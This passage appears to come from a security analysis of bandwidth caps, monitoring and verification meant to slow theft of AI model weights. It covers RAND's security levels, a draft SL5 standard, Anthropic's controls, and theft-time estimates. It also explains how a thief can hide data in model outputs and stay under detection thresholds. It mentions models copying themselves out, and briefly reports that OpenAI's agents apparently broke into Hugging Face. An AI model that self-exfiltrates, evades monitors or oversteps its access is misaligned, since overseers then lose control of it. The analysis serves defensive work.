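Each of these caseloads covers only organisations that bought one company's services, so none is a random sample of break-ins. A change in the services can also change the statistics. When Sophos began to offer investigations by the hour, it took on many small cases of compromised email accounts. Its 2026 cases also include customers whose systems it already monitored, and these customers presumably notice intruders sooner than most. That may explain part of the gap between Sophos's three days and Mandiant's 14.

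The median also depends on the mix of attackers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, double the previous year's share, and the company attributes the longer median largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers. The 122-day figure is more relevant to a developer of frontier models than the 14-day figure, because the states that might want its weights are more likely to behave like spies than like extortionists.

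Even 122 days is probably too low for the most careful spies, because nobody can count an intrusion that is still undetected. The CIA task force that examined the agency's own loss wrote that if the thief had given the files to a hostile state and nobody had published them, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss".

Thieves who want money have to reveal themselves. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the break-in 44% of the time. Across all of Mandiant's cases, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52%, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. A state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to announce the theft, and outsiders might have nothing to notice.

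### Records and blind spots

Long intrusions can also outlast the logs needed to investigate them. In *M-Trends 2026*, his summary of Mandiant's findings, Kutscher (2026) warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Like the CIA, they can't determine how the intruder got in or how much was stolen when they discover an intrusion that has lasted more than a year.

Byte counts are small enough to keep much longer. One eight-byte count per minute adds up to about 4.5 megabytes over 393 days, so a developer could keep the counts for each of 10,000 servers in about 45 gigabytes, less than half the size of one compressed model. The developer would have to protect the records from the intruder. Mandiant advises sending logs immediately to a central store, since some intruders erase them.

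Kutscher also reports that spies target routers and other network equipment because these devices often can't run the security software that organisations install on ordinary computers. A developer might enforce an egress cap on such equipment, so the independent counters that Greenblatt proposed would be useful even in an ordinary data centre.

Storage systems have a similar weakness. Many servers are virtual machines, which share one physical computer and keep their disks as files on a common storage system. According to Mandiant, attackers can copy these files without logging in to the server that uses them. If a developer kept weights on such a disk, a rule against reading them from inside the server would not prevent this kind of theft.

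### From records to weights

The Equifax attackers could use the data they had stolen at any point. If somebody had discovered them halfway through, they might still have had the details of tens of millions of people. WikiLeaks likewise did not need the Gold folder. By October 2017 it had published material on 35 tools, all from only two parts of the network.

An incomplete copy of a model is probably worth much less than a complete one. Despite RAND's warning about partial copies, a random tenth of a single model's weights would be of little use on its own. Stopping the Equifax theft after 38 days might have saved half the records, while stopping a weight theft halfway through might save nearly all of the model's value. A detection time that was much too slow for Equifax could therefore be fast enough for a model developer.

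Past thefts are much weaker evidence about whether a cap would work. Neither Equifax nor the CIA appears to have had a fixed limit on outgoing data, so neither theft shows how a thief would respond to one. A thief who met a cap might give up, compress the files further, or look for an exempt path, such as the file-transfer servers Cl0p used to steal data from its MOVEit victims.

Misconfigured controls are a more predictable problem. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in more than 90% of its cases, and that weaknesses in accounts and passwords played a material role in nearly 90%. It often found evidence of the attack in logs that nobody had connected in time. A cap is simple, but it can stop working without anyone noticing, as Equifax's inspection device did.

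## Security levels and developers' commitments

A developer that limits egress has to decide how tight the limit should be, which connections it should cover and who should check that it works. RAND suggested figures in its 2024 report, and in 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for RAND's most demanding security level. Anthropic has implemented a limit but hasn't published its size.

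### RAND's figures for SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also applies every measure from SL1 to SL3. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to other servers inside the company. From SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places and begins to restrict output.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Restriction on outbound data | RAND's example | For a 1 TB model |
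|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Insiders, or about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million | One of three for each copy: reviewed functions, capped output or an isolated room | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for capped output | Under 10 GB a year |
| SL4 | About 100 people with a year and up to $10 million | A hardware cap on all connections combined | 5% of the weights' size a year | 50 GB a year |
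| SL5 | About 1,000 people with years and up to $1 billion | An isolated network, or hardware that runs the model but can't output the weights | 50 GB a month, for the isolated network | 600 GB a year |

The three figures cover different things, which is why the permitted amount rises with the security level instead of falling. The 1% at SL3 applies only to researchers who run their own code beside the weights. A public service at SL3 can use the text interface, for which RAND sets no total and relies on monitoring to catch unreadable output, unusually long connections and sudden increases in traffic.

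RAND also recommends limiting how fast each customer can use the model. It estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, a thief would probably need months to extract all the weights. That estimate is very cautious for a single account, which would take about 149 years to extract a terabyte at 17 bits per token. But 10,000 accounts together would need only five days, so RAND also advises developers to look for unusual patterns across all users.

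Some of the SL3 figures are inconsistent. A researcher who used the full quota of one gigabyte a month would take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1% of a one-terabyte model. RAND's access rules allow up to 100 people to use this kind of interface, twice the 50 accounts in its example. If all 100 had the quota, they could take out 1.2 terabytes a year, more than the whole model.

### The hardware cap at SL4

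SL4 extends the limit to every continuous connection between the "protected setup" that holds the weights and the outside world. Hardware has to enforce the limit, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. RAND gives 5% a year as an example and says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately.

The protection depends heavily on whether the annual limit is 5% of the model's uncompressed size or 5% of its compressed size. A thief could take a 100-gigabyte compressed copy of a one-terabyte model in two years if the limit is based on the uncompressed size, but would need 20 years if it is based on the compressed size.

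RAND also lets the protected setup be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. If each setup has its own 5% allowance, a developer with 100 setups could release five terabytes a year, so it would also need a limit on the total across all of them.

A busy public service can't operate under such a cap. Fifty gigabytes a year is 137 megabytes a day, enough for about 68,000 answers of a thousand tokens. The example site in earlier sections sends 500 million such answers a day, over 7,000 times as many. The 11-fold text compression that Rinberg and colleagues measured would raise the allowance to about 750,000 answers a day. SL4 as RAND describes it could therefore suit a research group or a service with a few thousand users, but a popular chatbot would need either a much higher percentage or a much larger model.

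Several other SL4 measures support the cap:

- All traffic to and from the setup passes through special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code. It accepts only simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to fine-tune it.
- Monitoring logs cross a data diode to a separate, isolated network, so an intruder can't edit them afterwards.
- Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for approval. An intruder who has taken over several employees' computers then can't propose and approve a change overnight.
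- Software inside the setup continually tries to copy itself to an address on the internet, and a team of people looks for less obvious ways out.

The last measure addresses the problem at Equifax, where an inspection device had stopped working and nobody noticed. A developer that runs a simulated theft every day should find out within a day if a cap has failed, at least on the routes it tests.

RAND counts defences in "independent security layers", each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. It recommends two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A cap could count as one of these layers only if it runs on separate hardware rather than in the servers' own software.

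### Isolation at SL5

RAND offers two ways to store the weights at SL5. One is a network with no outside connections, which RAND expects developers to use for training and much of their research. At most 50 gigabytes may leave it each month by any means, including portable drives and paper. Several people must review and approve each removal, and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, these limits allow 10 gigabytes per device and five full devices a month.

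The monthly allowance doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it protects large models better than small ones. Ten full devices could hold a 100-gigabyte compressed copy, and someone could carry them out within two months. Review makes this allowance safer than the same allowance on a network cable, because a thief would have to get stolen data past several reviewers ten times, whereas an intruder could send it over a cable without any review.

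The second way is to keep the weights in a version of the hardware modules that protect encryption keys. The device would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no function that outputs the weights. RAND expects public services at SL5 to depend on such devices, though it knew of none that existed. It listed many unsolved design problems, including how to copy weights between devices when a service needs more capacity and how to stop a customer from working out the weights from fine-tuning results.

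When RAND published the report, it concluded that no developer could reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about how much security was possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

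The dispute over output limits described at the start of this report is part of a wider disagreement among experts. The most controversial measures at the upper levels were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and estimates of their benefits and drawbacks varied widely. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease this conflict, because a researcher who can use the weights only through a capped channel poses less risk than one who can read the file.

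The experts agreed much more on confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted outside the processor. RAND describes overwhelming support for it, although the technology wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. Confidential computing complements an egress cap because an intruder who can't read the weights on the server has nothing useful to send, and the cap still slows the theft if the encryption fails.

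### Control SC-7(10) in the draft SL5 standard

RAND warned against treating its levels as a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, set out to write one. Version 0.1 of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is a preliminary draft from March 2026 that developers can adopt voluntarily. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware.

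The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and adds guidance for AI developers. Control SC-7(10) in the catalogue requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test whether it has succeeded. Each organisation decides how often to test.

For model weights, the draft addresses the first part mainly through a hardware-enforced cap on each weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring for hidden data, analysis of traffic patterns and a running total of bandwidth used, but rely on the cap if these fail.

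The draft gives no figure. Developers should set the limit according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that a theft would take unacceptably long for the thief. Suppose a developer assumes that a thief can compress a one-terabyte model to 100 gigabytes, and wants the theft to take at least five years. The cap is then

100 GB / 5 years = 20 GB a year, or about 5 kilobits per second.

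A standard 10-megabit link is about 2,000 times too fast and could carry the compressed copy in less than a day. The developer would need slower or purpose-built equipment to meet the draft's requirement for a hardware limit.

### Whether internal research fits under the limit

The draft excludes public services, so the output that has to leave an enclave is more likely to be small compared with the model, which the control depends on. The draft's main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose best model is worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers.

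But automated researchers can write a lot. If 10,000 AI agents in the enclave each sent a million tokens of code and commands a day to computers outside it, they would send 20 gigabytes daily, enough to use up the year's allowance from the previous example in one day.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this. The developer can move systems that exchange a lot of data with the model into the enclave, so that the traffic stays inside. It can also remove the model's reasoning, combine results or extract only the information that people need. In their most ambitious suggestion, the strongest model writes only a high-level plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave carry it out. A plan of 2,000 tokens takes about four kilobytes, so a cap of 20 gigabytes a year would allow more than 13,000 plans a day.

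This works only if the weaker models can follow the plans. If they keep failing, researchers will want the stronger model to write the code itself and will ask for a higher cap. Moving more systems into the enclave also adds risk, because each additional program is one that an attacker might exploit. The draft therefore allows only authorised, signed software to run there.

The draft also mentions the possibility that an AI model might try to copy itself out. It contains no measures specifically against this, though Thiergart and colleagues say defences against states largely cover it. A physical limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model is sending it.

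### Anthropic's controls and their scope

Anthropic introduced its egress controls in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. It was concerned that the model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

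Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the bandwidth limit more unusual and experimental than its other security controls, many of which follow established practice. It doesn't give the size of the limit or the time a theft would take. The company sees the bandwidth controls as preparation for a possible further step, moving the weights and other important assets to networks with no outside connection.

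ASL-3 has a narrower scope than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. It is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excludes states that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks. It made these exclusions because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do.

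RAND's SL3 and ASL-3 also differ in which insiders they cover. SL3 covers people such as a senior member of the research team. ASL-3 covers only employees who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access.

Such employees still face obstacles. Anthropic requires anyone who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A bandwidth limit also slows every thief who uses the network, including those the standard excludes. The exclusions show which attackers Anthropic claims to stop, and a developer worried about state espionage would need stronger evidence than ASL-3 was designed to provide.

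### How firm the commitment is

Anthropic's policy at the time set security goals but left most of the methods open. For access and perimeters, Anthropic expected measures such as encryption, physical security and tighter control of who can reach the weights, but the policy didn't mention a bandwidth limit. Anthropic also said it might change the ASL-3 measures, or switch them off if it found a model didn't need them. It therefore remained free to replace the egress controls it reported using.

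Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still listed these controls. That month the company also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and says the new version was meant partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps these parts.

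Outsiders can check the roadmap and reports for changes in the egress controls. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, considers both documents valuable for transparency but notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". It hopes that other companies will publish similar documents but worries that some will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

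The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, Google DeepMind's former chief information security officer, Vijay Bolina, and Anthropic's Jason Clinton. The draft says that being thanked doesn't mean endorsing everything in it, so the acknowledgments don't commit any company to an egress limit. The changes OpenAI announced after its 2026 incidents restrict where its agents can connect but don't limit how much data they can send.

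| Source | Measure | How specific | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Output limits from SL3, a hardware cap at SL4, isolation at SL5 | Example percentages and volumes | None to report: these are recommendations |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | A hardware cap on each weight enclave | A method for setting the cap, but no figure | None to report: this is a draft |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Egress controls in operation | No figure | Outside audits of the ASL-3 design, with no published test of the cap |
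| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | A roadmap, risk reports and outside review | Applies to the company's safety work in general | GovAI considers it largely self-reported |

### What an outside check could establish

Anthropic says that third-party auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. It also holds several general security certificates, including ISO 27001, and pays outside specialists to attack its systems. None of this shows how long a thief would need to remove the weights, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

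Developers have reasons to keep the details of their egress limits secret. A thief who knows an alarm's exact threshold can stay just below it, and RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat details of their weight security as sensitive. A developer could still let an auditor measure the cap and publish only the result that matters to outsiders, such as the minimum time needed to exfiltrate a tenth of the weights.

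An auditor with full control of an inference server could test the cap by trying to send out a harmless 10-megabyte file. At the 5 kilobits per second calculated earlier, this should take about four and a half hours. If the file arrives in a second, the cap isn't working on that route. The auditor should then repeat the test from many servers at once to check the limit on the whole site.

Finding the routes by which weights could leave takes more skill than measuring their speed. From SL3 onwards, RAND recommends giving an expert outside team the system's design, its code, employees' credentials and any other access the team asks for. Such a team could look for a forgotten backup connection or a transfer server exempt from the limits, which a speed test on the main exit would miss.

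## How much time the limits buy

An egress limit has done its job if the defender can stop a theft before it finishes:

copying time > detection time + response time.

Detection time runs from the first stolen byte until a person or an automated system recognises the theft. Response time runs from then until no more weights can leave. Rinberg and colleagues list typical response steps, such as freezing accounts and keys, isolating servers and storage, and saving the logs. A thief who loses nine servers out of ten can continue on the last one, so the response has to close every route. The thief keeps any weights already copied. A thief who copies 60% of them, loses access and breaks in again a month later needs only the other 40%, provided the developer still runs the same model.

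### Noticed and hidden thieves

A detection system forces a thief to choose between stealing quickly and staying unnoticed. A thief who chooses speed fills the whole link, expecting to set off alarms, and tries to finish before anyone can act. One who wants to stay hidden uses only a limited share of the traffic to try to avoid raising any alarm.

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into fast, intermediate and slow regimes. An egress cap is meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, which last days or weeks. Verifying the model's answers is meant to turn those into slow ones, which may last longer than the model stays valuable. The boundaries also depend on how quickly the defender can respond. A 30-hour theft is intermediate for a company with a night shift and an automatic cut-off, but fast for one whose security staff go home for the weekend.

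Verification may also deter some thieves. Rinberg and colleagues argue that random checks can do this even if they miss many attempts, as long as accounts belong to identifiable people and the penalty is high enough. Deterrence fails if the thief can take everything in a single action, so it depends on the cap. It is also weak against a foreign intelligence service, whose officers have little to fear from a closed account.

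### A worked example

Suppose a site runs a two-terabyte model and produces half a terabyte of text a day. Compression with a shared language model shrinks the text tenfold, to 50 gigabytes. The developer doubles this to allow for busy periods and caps outbound traffic at 100 gigabytes a day. A standard 10-megabit link could enforce roughly this cap in hardware.

Under the cap, a thief who uses the link's full capacity and is noticed needs 20 days to copy the uncompressed weights. Compressing the weights fourfold, to 500 gigabytes, cuts this to 5 days, and compressing them sixteenfold, to 125 gigabytes, cuts it to 30 hours. Without a cap, a 10-gigabit-per-second link would carry the 500 gigabytes in less than seven minutes. If copying starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 30-hour theft ends at midnight on Saturday and the 5-day theft ends at 6 p.m. the following Wednesday.

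Suppose verification limits a hidden thief to 0.5% of the cap, or half a gigabyte a day. Stealing the weights then takes 1,000 days if they are compressed fourfold and 250 days if compressed sixteenfold.

These two figures are optimistic. Rinberg and colleagues calculated their 0.5% as a share of the full capacity of uncompressed tokens, which at this site is 500 gigabytes a day. That share would let through 2.5 gigabytes a day, and the two thefts would take 200 and 50 days. Half a gigabyte a day, spread over the site's roughly 250 billion daily tokens, is 0.016 hidden bits per token. On one model that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, leaks of 0.03 bits per token went undetected for the whole test. At that rate, the thefts would take about 530 and 130 days.

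The next table starts from fourfold compression of the weights and half a gigabyte of hidden data a day, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Noticed thief | Hidden thief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 1,000 days |
| The weights don't compress | 20 days | 4,000 days |
| The weights compress sixteenfold | 30 hours | 250 days |
| The model is a tenth of the size | 12 hours | 100 days |
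| The site produces ten times as much text | 12 hours | 100 days |
| The text leaves uncompressed | 12 hours | 1,000 days |
| Headroom is 10% instead of 100% | 9 days | 1,000 days |
| Verification lets through 2.5 GB a day | 5 days | 200 days |

Compressing the text and reducing the headroom slow only a thief who is noticed, because the amount a hidden thief can take depends on how many tokens customers receive, not on how many bits it takes to send them. Better verification slows only the hidden thief. A thief can choose either method, so a developer needs both kinds of defence.

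Text compression might improve further. In an experiment in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and used it to compress the larger model's answers to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, the example site could lower its cap to about 63 gigabytes a day, and a thief who is noticed would need 8 days instead of 5. But Roger's larger model always chose its most likely token, which makes its answers easier to predict than those of most commercial services.

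### The chance of finishing unseen

Brown and colleagues estimate the thief's chance of success as

(1 − p)^T,

where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the length of the theft in days. They set p at 0.1%, which they call highly situational, and assume that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. With that value, their text-only theft of 6,000 days has a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the weights 32-fold shortens it to 188 days and raises the chance to 83%.

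At 0.1% a day, half of all thieves would still be undetected after 693 days. The dwell times that Mandiant reports suggest a higher value. If the daily chance were constant, the median of 122 days for espionage would imply a p of about 0.57%, and the median of 14 days for all cases about 4.8%. The thief's chance of finishing unseen is then:

| Length of theft | p = 0.1% | p = 0.57% | p = 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
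| 30 hours | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |
| 5 days | 99.5% | 97% | 78% |
| 20 days | 98% | 89% | 37% |
| 250 days | 78% | 24% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 days | 37% | 0.3% | practically zero |

Ordinary security monitoring is unlikely to catch a 5-day theft at any of these rates. Against a noticed thief, the developer needs an alarm that responds to traffic volume. The outcome against a hidden thief depends almost entirely on p, which nobody knows for model weights. Dwell times are an imperfect guide, partly because they include the days before any copying began.

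The formula also leaves out response time. If the defender needs R days to stop a theft after detecting it, detection in the last R days comes too late. The thief's chance of success then rises to (1 − p)^(T − R), or to 100% if T is no more than R. If the daily chance of detection is 4.8%, a three-day response time raises the success rate of a 5-day theft from 78% to 91%.

Even a conspicuous intrusion can take days to trace. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face until July 20, 2026, nine days after the break-in began.

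### Why a fixed detection rate misleads

If the daily chance of detection, p, is the same at any copying speed, a thief should copy as fast as possible, because fewer days mean fewer chances of being caught. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a more active thief may be easier to notice.

Suppose a theft takes 100 days with a 0.2% daily risk of failure, which gives the thief an 82% chance of success. Doubling the speed cuts the theft to 50 days. If the daily risk stays the same, the chance of success rises to 90%. If the risk doubles as well, the chance stays at 82%. If the risk quadruples, the chance falls to 67%, so the thief would do better at the slower speed.

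Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues provide some evidence that a thief's risk of detection can rise faster than the speed of the theft. On the model Qwen3-32B, their test typically raised an alarm after 85 answers when the thief hid 0.026 bits per token, and after 30 answers at 0.047 bits. The faster thief sent 1.8 times as much data in each answer but was caught after about a third as many answers, and so stole roughly a third less data. This is one model and one kind of test, but it suggests that a careful thief would slow down.

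A defender could plan for this by estimating a separate p for each rate of copying and assuming the thief picks the best rate for the theft. The defense may be weakest at a moderate rate, just below the one that sets off the volume alarm.

### Would a thief who filled the link be noticed?

Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that the limits would be a cheap way to nearly rule out theft over the network, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. The 60% estimate depends largely on his view that a thief could use only a small part of the outgoing traffic.

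He reasoned that even a thief who had broken into most of the developer's computers would struggle to generate a huge amount of fake customer traffic for long without attracting attention. The thief would therefore have to alter answers to real customers, who might notice if the answers became strange or worse. He also suggested having a separate program paraphrase each answer before it left. Methods of hiding data that survive paraphrasing carry very few bits, but this defense requires that the thief cannot control the paraphrasing program or learn how it works. Paraphrasing would also change the text that a verification server has to check, so it would have to happen after the check.

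The argument that theft would crowd out real customers is strongest when the cap is tight. At the example site, half the cap is headroom, so a thief can send 50 gigabytes a day without displacing any answers to customers. The theft then takes 10 days with fourfold compression of the weights and 2.5 days with sixteenfold compression. Customers have no reason to complain, so the defender has to notice that outbound traffic has doubled. If the cap is only 10% above normal traffic, the thief can send 5 gigabytes a day, and the theft takes 100 days with fourfold compression and 25 days with sixteenfold.

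### Growing traffic and smaller models

A service's output can grow much faster than the size of its model. If the example site's output grew about as fast as OpenAI's API traffic, by a factor of 2.5 every six months, and the site raised its cap to match, then a year later the thief who gets noticed would need 19 hours instead of 5 days to copy out the weights.

Growth in traffic also helps a thief who is already inside. If the hidden thief's allowance rises with traffic, the theft that would have taken 1,000 days finishes in just under a year, and the one that would have taken 250 days finishes in a little over five months. A single site may run out of processors before its traffic grows that much, but a developer who relies on a leak being slow should recalculate the time whenever traffic rises.

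Smaller models are easier to steal, because there is less to copy and heavy use requires a higher cap to let their output through. Greenblatt was unsure how much it mattered to protect them. The question has become more pressing since he wrote, because developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer instead of making it bigger. But the extra reasoning doesn't require a higher cap if it stays inside the data center.

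### States and insiders

The time estimates assume that the limiter works and that the thief uses the network. A powerful state may be able to defeat the limiter or steal the weights without using the network. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, argued that advanced states can compromise almost any target if they are willing to pay for it. He cited the theft of designs for the American F-35 fighter, in which Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used that access to reach others. Attackers could similarly get in through the supplier of a network counter. States can also place spies on a company's staff.

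Ladish also said that most attacks by states are never detected. He based this on leaked NSA records, which list many targets that never appeared in public reports of break-ins. Some victims may have detected an attack and kept quiet, so the comparison doesn't prove his claim, but it is a reason to doubt that p is as high as 0.57% for the most capable spies.

A cap still makes theft harder for a state that does use the network. Ladish noted that attackers can spend millions of dollars finding a previously unknown software flaw, and that each use risks revealing it to the defenders. A theft that takes 250 days instead of seven minutes exposes the flaw for longer, and the attacker must keep access through software updates, staff changes and replaced machines, perhaps by using several such flaws.

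Greenblatt explicitly excluded physical theft from his 25%. His examples were people drilling through the walls, smuggling out storage devices, or hiding a small robot in the building during construction to drill its way out later with the data. He considered it a big win to force attackers into such methods. That seems right for criminals working from abroad, but it is less reassuring if the attacker is a state that can recruit a technician.

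### Using the model in place

An intruder who runs the model on the developer's servers only has to send out its output. A million tokens of plans or code take up about two megabytes, or 0.002% of the example site's daily cap.

Lead time gives little protection against hijacking, because the attacker can use the model from the first hour. The defender therefore has to detect the misuse itself, by accounting for processor time and matching every run of the model to a customer's request. However, the misuse stops when the developer regains control.

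### When a slow theft stops mattering

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until something equally good is available without stealing. That might be an open-weight model, the thief's own next model, or one that the thief has distilled from a competitor's answers. If this happens L days after release, and the thief starts copying S days after release and needs T days, then

days of advantage = L − S − T.

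The thief also has to subtract any time spent on repairing compressed weights. For a thief who starts on the day of release, and ignoring repairs, the formula gives:

| Length of theft | Equal model after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 178 days | 360 days | 725 days |
| 50 days | 133 days | 315 days | 680 days |
| 250 days | none | 115 days | 480 days |
| 1,000 days | none | none | none |

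The 250-day theft gives the thief no advantage if rivals catch up in six months, but well over a year's advantage if they need two years. So a developer can't call a delay long enough without saying how far ahead its model is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could "erase potentially years of technological advantage". If leads last that long, a delay of 250 days is far too short.

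L also depends on the thief. A laboratory close to the frontier may catch up on its own within months, while a criminal group has to wait for someone to publish an equally capable model. An average gap between open and closed models can mislead, because an open model may match a closed one at writing code but remain behind it at finding software flaws. The developer should use the gap for the ability that worries it most.

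If a stolen model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models have made it commercially obsolete. A thief could remove safety training meant to prevent this, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. The theft adds little to the danger only once people can get the same help elsewhere, which could take much longer than commercial obsolescence if developers of open models deliberately leave such knowledge out.

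Retiring a model can also end a slow theft. If the developer replaces the example model after six months and removes the old weights from every connected server, a hidden thief taking half a gigabyte a day would have 91 of the 125 gigabytes needed for a sixteenfold-compressed copy. The thief would then have to start again on the new model. But if traffic had grown as fast as OpenAI's, the thief would have finished about three weeks before the replacement.
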